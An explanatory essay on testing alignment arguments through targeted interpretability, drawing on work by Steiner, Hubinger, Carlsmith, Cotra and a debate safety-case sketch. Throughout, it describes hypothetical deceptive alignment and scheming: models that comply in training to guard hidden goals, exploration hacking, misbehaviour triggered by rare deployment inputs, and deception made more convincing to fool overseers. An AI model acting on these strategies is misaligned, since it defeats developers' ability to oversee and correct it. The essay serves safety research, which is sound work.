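# Testing alignment arguments with targeted interpretability instead of complete reverse engineering

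## The proposal and the background it needs

An alignment argument is a chain of reasoning about whether a trained AI system will pursue the aims its developers intend. Interpretability is the study of the numbers such a system computes between taking an input and giving an output. A practical question for both is whether someone must understand all of a system before anyone trusts it, or only the parts on which an argument about its safety depends.

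The more familiar goal of interpretability is to understand everything a neural network computes, which would let people check whether any of it was dangerous. In *Take 1*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Charlie Steiner (2022) argued that this will not happen for the systems that matter most. In a sentence or two, he proposed a less laborious approach, which is to work out good arguments about the system first and then look inside it only for the details those arguments use.

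### Weights, activations and the limits of testing

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. In a common design each neuron takes the outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the layer before, multiplies each by a number, adds up the results with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The multipliers $w$ are the network's weights (people usually count the constant $b$ as a weight too), and the output $a$ is the neuron's activation. Activations change from one input to the next, but weights don't.

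Training sets the network's weights. Developers supply examples, and an algorithm scores the network's output on each one, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The developers choose the data, the score and the layout of the network. Training gives them a very long list of numbers that works, but nobody has written down the procedure those numbers carry out.

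Tests during training may not show how a system will behave in deployment, which is its use after training. Suppose developers train an assistant to produce answers that human raters approve of. They might get a system that tries to help people or one that tries to win approval. As long as the raters can tell good help from bad, both systems give the same answers and earn the same scores, so these tests can't distinguish them. The systems behave differently later, on some task where a bad answer would fool the raters. (Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to protect a different goal of its own, is a related but worse case.) More testing helps if it reaches the situations where the two systems differ, but developers may not know what those are, or may have no safe way to stage them. Still, two networks of the same design that would act differently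 on some input must have different weights, and interpretability researchers hope that a person could recognise the difference.

### Features and circuits

A reader can learn very little from a list of activations, so researchers look for features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a single number that depends on the input, and count it as meaningful if it responds to something a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single neuron is such a feature, but more generally a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted sum $v_1a_1 + \dots + v_na_n$ of the activations of a layer's neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

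Researchers talk about directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues mainly studied, one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a layer with a dedicated car detector, which responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain that a layer of $n$ neurons has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, if some interference between them is acceptable.

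The main example in this research is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover the full circle of orientations, with some gaps. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested this in several ways. When they optimised an image to excite one of the neurons as strongly as possible, they always got curves. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's response, and his labels corresponded well to how strongly it fired. The fit is looser for weak responses. When each image is weighted by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, but they did not measure this.

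Olah and colleagues also explained the mechanism. They found that the curve detectors have strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then used the core ideas of that algorithm to build an artificial network by hand, and its curve neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as the natural ones do. Rebuilding a mechanism from one's own explanation is a demanding test, and few explanations in this field have been tested in a similar way.

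### What complete reverse engineering would take

Complete reverse engineering means explaining everything a network computes in terms a person can follow and verify. Bereska and Gavves describe the goal as a full specification of the computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode (a program in plain, human-readable steps). Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compared an unexplained network to a program whose variables have lost their meanings. He split the job into understanding every neuron and then understanding the weights between them, since a weight can't be interpreted until the neurons it connects are understood. At the time, his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He added that no human being understood any non-trivial network, and he challenged the field to fully understand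 just one.

InceptionV1 is tiny compared with a present-day language model, yet researchers had missed features even in the part they had explored best. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) re-examined the early layers with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. It found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family and were invisible to anyone examining neurons one at a time. This can be read as encouraging, since the newer tool also separated some of the mixed-up neurons into cleaner pieces. But it suggests being careful about claims to understand part of a network, even when that part is a few layers deep and good researchers have spent years on it.

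### Steiner's argument

Steiner criticizes any plan for making very powerful AI safe that depends on people turning networks into fine-grained pseudocode. He has two such plans in mind. In the more ambitious one, known as microscope AI, researchers learn how a first system does its clever work and build a second system that does the same work without the suspect parts. In the more modest one, an audit, they leave the first system as it is, read through its processes, and confirm that none of them does anything bad. Steiner claims that auditing will not come about through humans understanding the system in fine detail, though he does not claim that it is impossible.

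He starts by granting the success with curves, but notes that it is harder to show that the *other* neurons are not curve detectors than to show that a given neuron is one. To show this about the other neurons, he writes, researchers typically stop reasoning from first principles and run experiments, for instance by disabling those neurons and seeing whether the network can still recognise rainbows.

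Next he imagines extending the method until it explains how InceptionV1 tells dogs from cats. Researchers might work up from curve detectors to nose shapes and from spike detectors to fur textures, then find out how noses and fur affect the classification. The goal at each step would be an algorithm whose labeled parts do what their names suggest. Steiner expects this to stall because "neural networks leak". Many parts connect weakly to many others, and these weak connections matter to the network's success. He mentions a talk on transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which the speaker showed that the great majority of attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) had many weak connections. The speaker then focused on the heads with strong connections because those had the best chance of being explained.

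On this view, a network is much bigger than anyone's model of it, and it uses the extra size. Large flows of information account for most of what it computes, and smaller and smaller adjustments add to them. Olah and colleagues report something similar about their best example, the curve detectors. They mention a long tail of smaller connections into the detectors, and many small weights whose role they do not understand. A scientist who wants to know how a network detects curves can reasonably leave out the tail, but an auditor has less reason to do so, because the tail could contain what the auditor is worried about.

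Steiner expects that researchers would attach plausible labels to high-level features and draw plausible circuits between them. They would then test this account by swapping the network's perception of dogs and cats, and find the swap brittle. Even after tuning it to work on a small set of images, they would find information flowing through routes they had not accounted for.

This is Steiner's forecast, and he did not run the experiment. The work on InceptionV1 gives some reason to think he is too pessimistic about high-level features themselves. Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head circuit across four layers, in which separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to both. In his talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, as the explanation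 predicts. That result shows that the detector matters, but it doesn't rule out other contributions, and an account of dog heads covers only a small part of what goes into the choice between dog and cat. Steiner's argument depends on what such explanations leave out, and on that point the InceptionV1 work is closer to supporting him.

In an audit, researchers would therefore catch some bad processes, most reliably the largest and most obvious ones, but they could not guarantee anything about the small-scale computation they had not explained.

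Steiner therefore wants "actually good" abstract arguments about a system's alignment properties before its training run begins, so that interpretability only has to check the details relevant to those arguments. In the case of the assistant described earlier, someone might argue that a system cannot tailor its answers to please its raters without computing, somewhere, what they will think of an answer. Researchers who accept that premise can look for this prediction and test whether the assistant's answer depends on it, without having to work out unrelated details such as how the assistant conjugates French verbs.

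Steiner does not explain why the arguments should come before training, but there are good reasons to make them early, because they can still change the design and they commit people to what they will look for before they see what is easy to find. He adds that some of the arguments should be about whether trials on toy problems can justify confidence in a design. He also allows methods that fall short of mechanistic understanding, such as using human feedback to modify a network in a meaningful way without knowing what every changed weight does. He says confidence in those methods would have to come from even more abstract arguments, so the proposal depends heavily on the arguments being good.

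### The replies, and an earlier remark

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, quoted the sentences about abstract arguments in a comment and said he particularly appreciated the point. He was agreeing with the proposal and did not comment on the pessimism around it. Beren Millidge, commenting as "beren", agreed "broadly" with the whole piece. He thought nobody would have a full mechanistic understanding of every circuit in a transformative system in time for it to matter, though people might manage it for much smaller models.

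Millidge nevertheless defended mechanistic research because it supplies evidence about real networks that theorising alone cannot. He also guessed that about a fifth of the circuits do most of the work, and that a behaviour such as deception needs large-scale coordination across the network. If so, people who understood the main circuits would have a good chance of catching it. Steiner answered that this depends on what "work" means. If it means reducing the training loss (for a language model, the penalty for predicting text badly), then a few components probably do account for most of it. But he said that a lot of important cognition goes into the last hundredth of a bit of loss and can greatly affect what the model can do. They disagreed about whether a dangerous trait would be large or small inside a network, and neither offered evidence on that.

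Millidge's remaining argument was that general methods could lead to automated tools, which would greatly reduce the work humans have to do. This partly avoids Steiner's objection, which is to *human* understanding of fine detail. But it supports complete reverse engineering less than it first appears to, because the tools Millidge imagines would find the parts of a network that are responsible for a given behaviour or that might be deceptive, and someone would have to specify what to look for.

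Adam Shimi had made much the same observation in 2021, in a discussion of transparency (roughly, interpretability for the sake of safety) and artificial general intelligence. In the exchange preserved in *All of jylin04's Comments + Replies*, Shimi said that many people in the field considered transparency useful and perhaps necessary. He thought few people worked on it partly because of personal fit, and partly because, without research on alignment proper, transparency does not seem that useful "if we don't know what to look for". Steiner arrived at the proposal because networks are hard to read, but Shimi's worry would apply even if they were easy to read, since someone with a complete record of a network's computation would still need to know which parts to worry about.

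### What Steiner left open

Steiner's post gives no example of an abstract argument that he considers good enough, so a reader cannot tell how much such an argument would have to establish, or how many there might be. He also does not say how to get from an argument to the relevant details. Arguments about alignment use words like "goal" and "expects", but neurons are not labeled with these terms. Researchers have to decide what a goal would look like as a pattern of activations, and a mistake in that decision would invalidate the check, however carefully they carried it out.

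His own objection also applies to checking some premises. If a premise is that a particular component does a particular job, researchers can study that component and ignore most of the rest of the network, which is far less work than complete reverse engineering. But many of the premises people care about are claims that something is absent, such as the claim that the assistant doesn't compute what its raters will think anywhere in the network. Checking a claim like this resembles the harder task in the curve example, which was to show that the other neurons are *not* curve detectors. A targeted check reduces the number of questions, but answering even one question of this kind requires examining the whole network, including its weak connections.

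## Writing out the argument and finding the premises that inspection can test

An argument has to be written down before anyone can look inside a network for the details it uses. This means listing the premises, identifying what each one is about, and checking whether the conclusion would still follow without it. These steps require no interpretability tools, and they can show that a premise people hoped to check by inspecting the network is about something else.

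### An argument for expecting deception

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) explains deceptive alignment with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but its current goal is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and the first two runs are training. If the robot goes to B in either of those, the training algorithm changes its goal to A. After the second run, nothing changes its goal. The robot knows all of this and wants to reach B in as many of the five runs as possible.

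If the robot goes to B on the first run, it reaches B only once, because training then rewrites its goal. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times. With $N$ runs of which the first $T$ are training, going straight to B yields one visit and waiting yields $N - T$, so waiting is better whenever $N - T > 1$. Throughout training, the waiting robot behaves exactly like a robot that wants A.

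Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions for this, and the grid shows why each one matters. The model's goal has to extend past the next change to its weights, because a robot whose goal covered only the current run would go straight to B. The model must also represent the fact that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is, or it has no reason to give up B now. Finally, it must predict that the threat of modification will end. If the robot predicted that training would last for all $N$ runs, waiting would gain it nothing. These conditions assume that the model has a goal and searches for actions that serve it, an assumption researchers have tried to test in small networks.

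Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines nearly the same danger. His "schemer" is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He lists similar prerequisites but defines "episode" more carefully, as the stretch of time over which training actually pushes the model to care about consequences. This can be longer than the unit developers call an episode. The premise that a model's goal reaches beyond the episode is therefore partly about the model and partly about its training. Someone who inspected only the model might learn how far ahead it plans without knowing whether that is beyond the episode.

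Carlsmith also divides the claim that complying with training would serve a model's goals into two parts. The first, the goal-guarding hypothesis, is that a model that plays along with training will come out with goals it would still want promoted. The second is that those goals will later gain enough power to make the wait worthwhile. He finds neither obvious. Training keeps adjusting a model even while it complies, which he compares to stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity while a machine modifies your brain to make you stack better. By the end, you might care mainly about bricks. He credits Katja Grace with a further objection, that once a model complies whatever its goal is, the goal's content stops affecting its behaviour and could drift.

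Whether compliance protects a goal is a separate question from whether the model believes it does. The first is a fact about training and the second is a fact about the model, and a model that was wrong about this would still behave deceptively. Of the two, only the belief matters for concluding that a particular model is deceptively aligned. Predicting that a certain kind of training will tend to produce such models requires a reason to expect the belief, and the most likely reason is that the belief is true and the model is smart enough to recognize that. The prediction also requires a premise about which models training selects.

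### An argument for expecting safety

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. In the sketch, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre.

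The developers train this agent through debate. Two AI debaters argue over the answer to a question, a model that imitates human judgement decides the outcome, and training rewards them accordingly. The sketch has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
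3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction below some bound $\varepsilon$.
4. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the system can't do unacceptable harm.

Humans cannot check a superhuman system's answers directly, so for Claim 2 Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end, with a judge at the end of every branch. Such a debate would be too large to run, but they argue that two good debaters following a single branch would reach nearly the same answer, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who is better. Claim 4 depends partly on a count of bad actions, and they assume the worst about each one. If the agent takes $n$ actions between resets, about $\varepsilon n$ of them will be bad, and this has to stay well below the number $Z$ that successful sabotage would need.

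The weakest point is in claim 1. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which they call exploration hacking. Training could then settle without reaching the equilibrium. The sketch therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. They do not know how to get this evidence, and they strongly expect it to take new methods that look at the model's internals.

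| Argument | Premise | What it is about | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The model has a goal and picks actions that serve it | Internals | Yes |
| Deception | The goal differs from the intended one | Internals | Yes |
| Deception | The goal reaches beyond the training episode | Internals, and the training process for the length of an episode | Yes |
| Deception | The model knows it is in training and what training rewards | Internals | Yes |
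| Deception | The model expects compliance now to serve its goal later | Internals | Yes |
| Deception | Compliance really does protect the goal | Training process | For some forecasts, not for a verdict |
| Deception | The goal will gain enough power to repay the wait | Outside world | For a forecast, not for a verdict |
| Deception | Training tends to produce such models | Training process | For a forecast, not for a verdict |
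| Debate | Debaters with realistic computing power can reach the equilibrium | Training process | Yes |
| Debate | Training has converged | Training process | Yes |
| Debate | It converged on the equilibrium, with no exploration hacking | Training process and internals | Yes |
| Debate | Play at the equilibrium matches the exhaustive debate | Training process | Yes |
| Debate | The exhaustive debate finds the truth | Outside world | Yes |
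| Debate | Human judges make few systematic errors | Outside world | Yes |
| Debate | The judge model imitates them faithfully | Internals of the judge model | Yes |
| Debate | Small changes in the probabilities do not flip an answer | Outside world (the questions people ask) | For usefulness, perhaps not for safety |
| Debate | Continued training stops the error rate from rising | Training process | Yes |
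| Debate | Sabotage takes at least $Z$ bad actions | Outside world | Yes |
| Debate | The agent can't take $Z$ bad actions before a reset, or spread them over several | Outside world | Yes |

Every premise that a verdict about deception depends on concerns the model's internals, so inspection could in principle establish whether the model is deceptive. In the debate sketch, only two premises concern the agent's internals, and even complete knowledge of those internals would not show whether human judges can recognise a bad argument.

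The case for deception works only if all its premises hold, so a developer can block it by refuting one. The debate sketch also depends on a series of premises, but the developer has to defend all of them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can make a strong argument from the sketch with current techniques. They leave the space for evidence blank at two points. One is the claim that exploration hacking is the main way to miss the equilibrium, which they call mostly a hunch.

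### Four kinds of claim

Knowing that a premise concerns internals doesn't yet tell you how much work it takes to test. That depends on what it claims:

- Something is present, e.g. "this model represents the fact that it is in training".
- Something is absent, e.g. "nothing in this model predicts what will happen after the episode".
- Something causes behaviour, e.g. "the model gives good answers *because* it expects this to protect its goal".
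- Training tends to produce something, e.g. "this training method usually gives models long-term goals".

Presence is the easiest to establish because one convincing find is enough, but it is often not very informative. Carlsmith expects some advanced systems to know about their own training by default because the knowledge is useful for their tasks, so finding that knowledge in a model wouldn't mean the model was a schemer.

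Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the developers' objective could end up in a model. The model may adopt the objective as its own goal, or it may only learn that training selects for it. A search for a representation of the objective would succeed either way. To tell an aligned model from a deceptive one, researchers would have to find out what the representation causes the model to do. They can test this by changing the representation and seeing how the model's behaviour changes, but the result covers only the inputs they tried.

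Claims of absence take the most work to test, as they did with the curve detectors. In logical notation, with $P(c)$ meaning that part $c$ of the network does the worrying thing, a claim of presence is $\exists c\, P(c)$ and a claim of absence is $\forall c\, \neg P(c)$. The "for all" covers every component, every combination of components, and every input that could set off the computation. The inputs are especially hard to cover in the case of deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model has reason to act differently only when it detects a real opportunity. Carlsmith describes the input people care about most as one they cannot, by definition, safely test.

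Safety conclusions tend to depend on showing that something is absent. Refuting any one internal premise of the deception argument would clear a model of deceptive alignment, but that means showing that the model has no long-term goal, for example, or no knowledge of training. The developer can, however, choose which premise to test. One option, which Evan Hubinger calls precursor checking, is to look for something that the danger requires and that is easier to find than the danger itself, such as planning beyond a certain horizon. Researchers call a property that rules out the danger an acceptability predicate. Ruling out such planning still requires a claim about the whole network, but the planning is more definite than "deception".

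### Why inspecting one model cannot settle the counting argument

Much of the disagreement about deceptive alignment is over the premise about what training tends to produce. Hubinger and colleagues argued that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to real alignment. Most goals that fit the training data are not the intended one, and once a model understands what training selects for, training puts much less pressure on its goal to change. So the model probably keeps a wrong goal.

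Carlsmith calls a version of this the counting argument. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to value coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these goals would give it a reason to seek high reward during training, assuming that scheming would help it achieve them. So more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, and, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

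Carlsmith does not put most of his weight on this strict version, because it treats training as equally likely to pick any model on the list. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he ate. Large ratios can mislead too. Say there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training can at least halve the set of candidates. Then 100 steps can overcome the ratio, and a very large training run might have more than a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, but the example shows that a count means little until you know how strongly training selects and in which direction.

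He is swayed by a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023. He says this number is a gut estimate.

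*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives a parody with the same structure, which concludes that neural networks should always memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They don't, so something is wrong with the form of the argument. This objection seems decisive against the strict version. It is weaker against the hazy version, which already allows for the possibility that training may favour one kind of model, but what remains of that version is closer to a reason for worry than to a prediction.

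Inspection can't resolve this dispute, because the count is over models that training could have produced and didn't. Those models leave no trace in the weights of the one it did produce. Imagine an instrument that always recognises a schemer, and let $p$ be the share of training runs of a given kind that end in one. Someone who starts out thinking every value of $p$ equally likely has an average estimate of 1/2. After one clean model the estimate falls to 1/3, and after $n$ clean models from independent runs it is

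$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

so even ten clean models leave it at 1/12. Few developers would train their largest model ten times to find this out. For the verdict, though, a single reading from the same instrument would be enough, and the counting argument would no longer matter. Its practical use is in deciding how worried to be before anyone looks.

### When to run a training experiment instead

The natural way to test a claim about training is to train things. Cotra (2022), in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes the sort of result that would change her mind about the danger. She expects a capable enough model to "play the training game", meaning that it does whatever earns reward, including deceiving the people who rate it. The experiment that would move her has four steps:

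1. Show that a model has some capability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Describe further training that seems bound to encourage the use of it, such as a reward for approaching red objects.
3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects.
4. Show that the prediction was right.

She would want to see this repeatedly, in different domains. She reasons that anyone who expects a powerful model *not* to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way in which training fails to find the best strategy for reward. If people do know this, they should be able to make such predictions in simple cases. Inspecting the finished model could confirm that it responds to purple, but not that anyone could have predicted this beforehand.

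Carlsmith suggests experiments on individual premises. Researchers could take models that do not yet understand they are in training, train them on episodes of different lengths, and test how far ahead their goals extend, for example by checking whether they give up some gold coins now for more later. Such a model cannot detect that it is being tested, so its behaviour is fairly good evidence and researchers do not need to read its internals. For goal-guarding, he points to a proposal to train a model to misbehave only on inputs labelled "Deployment", continue with ordinary safety training, and check whether the misbehaviour survives.

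The usual worry about training experiments is that small models are too unlike the dangerous ones. Cotra compares this to aliens who expect a human spaceship in ten years and experiment on mice to learn whether humans will conquer them. In 2022 she thought that models lacked the creativity and the understanding of their own situation to play the training game. This objection weakens as models improve, but a model that understands its situation may also recognise the experiment. Training experiments are therefore the better test of premises about training, as long as the models have no reason to fake their behaviour, while inspection is better for checking whether a particular model is hiding something.

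### Training stories

Steiner wanted the arguments to exist before the training run, and Evan Hubinger had already proposed a template for such arguments, which he calls training stories. According to *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"*, a reader's summary of his post, a training story consists of a training goal and a training rationale. The training goal describes how the model the developers hope to get would work internally, and explains why any such model would be safe and do the task well. The training rationale explains why the training would produce such a model. It has to cover the constraints that any resulting model must satisfy, such as fitting the training data, and the "nudges" that make the desired model more likely than other models that satisfy those constraints.

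Hubinger's example is a cat classifier. In his story, training produces a network that recognises cats by the same visual cues that people use. Such a network is safe because nothing in it makes plans. By implication, failure would be a network that values classifying cats for its own sake and acts on this. The story is specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was partly wrong, since later evidence indicated that image networks diverge from human visual cues.

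The counting argument applies to the nudges in the template. Many models satisfy the constraints, so someone has to explain why training would choose a safe one. Hubinger warns that a rationale that relies only on nudges has to get everything right in advance, because nothing in it would reveal a mistake during training. Inspecting the model could reveal one. For this purpose, he prefers training goals that correspond to things people know how to look for and that break down into pieces they can check one at a time, which is close to what Steiner asked for.

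Filling in the template can show that there is nothing to inspect yet. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* applied the template to a plan to combine reinforcement learning in cooperative settings with tools for reading the model's internals. The training goal was too vague because nobody had described an internal algorithm that would make the model reliably cooperative, so there was nothing to look for with the tools. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* applied the template to OpenAI's idea of a language model that works as an alignment researcher. This showed that the plan's safety depends on the model having no goals and being unable to do anything except alignment research, which are both claims of absence.

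Hubinger also wants to know how much harm would result if a premise were slightly wrong, which a yes or no in a table doesn't show. In the debate sketch, an error rate twice as high as expected means twice as many bad actions, and the developers may have allowed for that. But a model that plans just far enough ahead to take the end of training into account may already have enough reason to deceive.

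### Are "goal" and "deception" too vague to test?

One could object that the premises only seem precise, because their words do not refer to anything definite in a network. The people who make these arguments partly agree. Carlsmith writes that much thinking about goal-directedness is still hazy, and he considers it quite likely that a model's goals will be a tangle of heuristics, impulses and patterns of attention. In that case, there may be no separate component that holds "the goal". Buhl and colleagues call scheming hard to conceptualise and formalise.

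Premises that use a vague word such as "goal" can still be testable, even if nobody settles what a goal really is. The word needs an operational definition, meaning one that says what to look for, and the argument has to hold when that definition replaces the word everywhere. In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues do this with "scheming". They drop the word from the premise about training and ask only whether the model is passing up substantial reward. If it isn't, and training mostly rewards correct answers, then the model has learned to give mostly correct answers, whatever its motives are.

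For deceptive alignment, "the model has a goal that reaches beyond the episode" could become "the model's choice between actions depends on its predictions of what will happen after the episode". If the model's choices don't depend on such predictions, the argument for deceptive alignment fails, as it should. A robot without this dependence could not go to A now in order to visit B later. If it wanted B, it would go there in the first run, and training would correct it. The definition applies to a messy collection of heuristics as well as to an orderly planner, because it refers only to predictions and choices. It excludes a model that has only learned to behave well when someone is watching, without predicting what will happen after the episode. Such a model could also be dangerous, and ruling it out takes a separate argument.

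The definition "a model is deceptive if it asserts things that it represents internally as false" does not work, though it appeals to researchers because they already have ideas about how to detect lies from a model's internals. It excludes the robot on the grid, which never asserts anything. It also excludes a language model that answers every question in training truthfully, because truthful answers earn reward, but that could still be waiting for an opportunity to act differently. And it may include a harmless model that writes false statements as dialogue for a villain. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore not test the premise.

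Whether a definition is adequate also depends on the argument that uses it. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. That is enough for their argument, because its last step uses only a bound on the number of wrong answers. The same definition would be useless in the argument about deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model can give correct answers throughout training.

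## Choosing a property that rules out the danger and can be verified

An acceptability predicate must be strong enough to rule out the danger and simple enough for a person with interpretability tools to confirm. Hubinger worked out what this requires in a research agenda he wrote around 2020, which was published unfinished in July 2022.

### Safe, acceptable and approved

Hubinger's framework uses three statements about a model $M$:

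- $S(M)$: the model lacks the dangerous trait, such as deceptive alignment. This is a weak kind of safety, and a model that does nothing at all would have it.
- $A(M)$: the model has the property that researchers chose to check. This is the acceptability predicate.
- $O(M)$: the overseer, after checking, believes that the model has that property. The overseer could be a team of engineers, or a person with help from another AI system.

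He then sets two basic conditions. The basic acceptability condition is that every acceptable model is safe:

$$A(M) \rightarrow S(M)$$

The basic oversight condition is that if a model is safe and the overseer thinks it is acceptable, then it really is acceptable:

$$S(M) \wedge O(M) \rightarrow A(M)$$

The second condition covers only safe models. Hubinger makes no assumption about how the overseer will judge an unsafe model, because that model may be trying to fool the overseer.

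Suppose that training could produce 1,000 different models, of which 900 are safe and 600 of those are acceptable. The overseer approves 550 of the acceptable models, none of the other safe ones, and 40 of the 100 unsafe ones. (These numbers are invented.) The three statements can combine in eight ways:

| Safe | Acceptable | Approved | Status in the framework | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Effective model space | 550 |
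| Yes | Yes | No | Buffer zone | 50 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Excluded by the oversight condition | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | Buffer zone | 300 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Excluded by the acceptability condition | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | Excluded by the acceptability condition | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | Danger zone, undetectable | 40 |
| No | No | No | Danger zone, detectable | 60 |

Both conditions hold, but about 7% of the approved models (40 of 590) are unsafe, compared with 10% of all the models, so the overseer's approval has not helped much. If the overseer approved all 100 unsafe models, both conditions would still hold, but about 15% of the approved models (100 of 650) would be unsafe, which is worse than having no check.

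Hubinger could have excluded the 40 by requiring the overseer to be right about every model. He thinks nobody is likely to meet that requirement, because it needs an overseer that no deceptive model can trick. So within his framework, the only way to exclude the 40 is to ensure that training never produces them.

### Conditions on the path that training takes

Training passes through a long sequence of models, each slightly different from the one before. Hubinger sets three conditions on this path:

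- **Safe initialisation.** Training does not start in the danger zone.
- **Buffer.** No single training step goes from the effective model space straight to the danger zone.
- **Oversight gradient.** Inside the buffer zone, every step takes the model further from the danger zone.

If all three hold, training never produces an unsafe model. Training starts outside the danger zone, a step from the effective model space can't reach the danger zone, and a step from the buffer zone leads away from it. The 40 models that would fool the overseer are still possible, but training never reaches them.

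Without safe initialisation, the model could be deceptive before anyone checks it. Hubinger thought a randomly initialised network was very unlikely to be deceptive, because deception requires some understanding of the training process. He was less sure about cases where developers start from an existing language model and then try to make it safe. That is now normal practice, so safe initialisation is harder to assume.

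If the buffer condition fails, a model can go from safe to deceptive in one step while the overseer approves of it before and after. Hubinger was especially worried about a buffer that seems to exist early in training and later disappears. At first, a model that starts to deceive does it badly, so the overseer notices. Once the model is more capable, it may hide its deception from the start. Small changes in weights can also cause large changes in behavior. If the overseer checks the model only every $N$ steps, the buffer has to be at least $N$ steps wide.

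If the oversight gradient condition fails, the overseer correctly detects that the model has become unacceptable, but training still moves the model into the danger zone.

The buffer and oversight gradient conditions are claims about the training process, so nobody can establish them by inspecting a finished model. A developer who applies an excellent check only once, at the end of training, is like someone choosing from the 590 approved models.

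### Training against the overseer's verdict

The overseer's opinion can influence the path only if it is part of training. Hubinger's method for this is relaxed adversarial training, which builds on a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model not to misbehave on them. Christiano pointed out that a deceptive model could behave well until it receives an input that the adversary can't produce. His example was the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A model that misbehaves only when given those primes will pass every test today, but it may receive them in deployment if somebody publishes them.

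Christiano therefore relaxed the adversary's task. The adversary doesn't have to produce the input and only has to describe it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls the description $\alpha$ and estimates the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment from two numbers. They are how likely such an input is, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it gets one:

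$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \;\ge\; P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha)$$

If one deployment in a thousand will contain the factors and the model would misbehave in 90% of those, the risk is at least 0.09%. The adversary looks for the description that maximizes the product of these two probabilities. The overseer can't run the model on the described input, so it has to estimate the probability of misbehavior by understanding the model's internals. This is why Hubinger concluded that the whole method depends on transparency.

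Good behaviour in training would be reassuring if deployment were just more of the same. Suppose a model misbehaves at random, at some fixed but unknown rate, and someone starts out thinking every rate equally likely. After $m$ clean training steps, the chance of at least one bad action in $n$ deployment steps is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

With a million training steps and ten thousand deployment steps, this is about 1%. The formula does not apply when the model can distinguish training from deployment, as the RSA-2048 model can.

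To train on the overseer's verdict, Hubinger subtracts the overseer's confidence from the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - P_{\text{overseer}}(A(M))$$

Training now favours any change that makes the overseer more confident, either by making the model acceptable or by making it look acceptable when it is not. If the overseer has caught a deceptive model, the easiest such change may be to make the deception more convincing. The developers would see the overseer's alarm stop after more training, just as they would if training had fixed the problem. This is why Hubinger treats even detectable deception as part of the danger zone.

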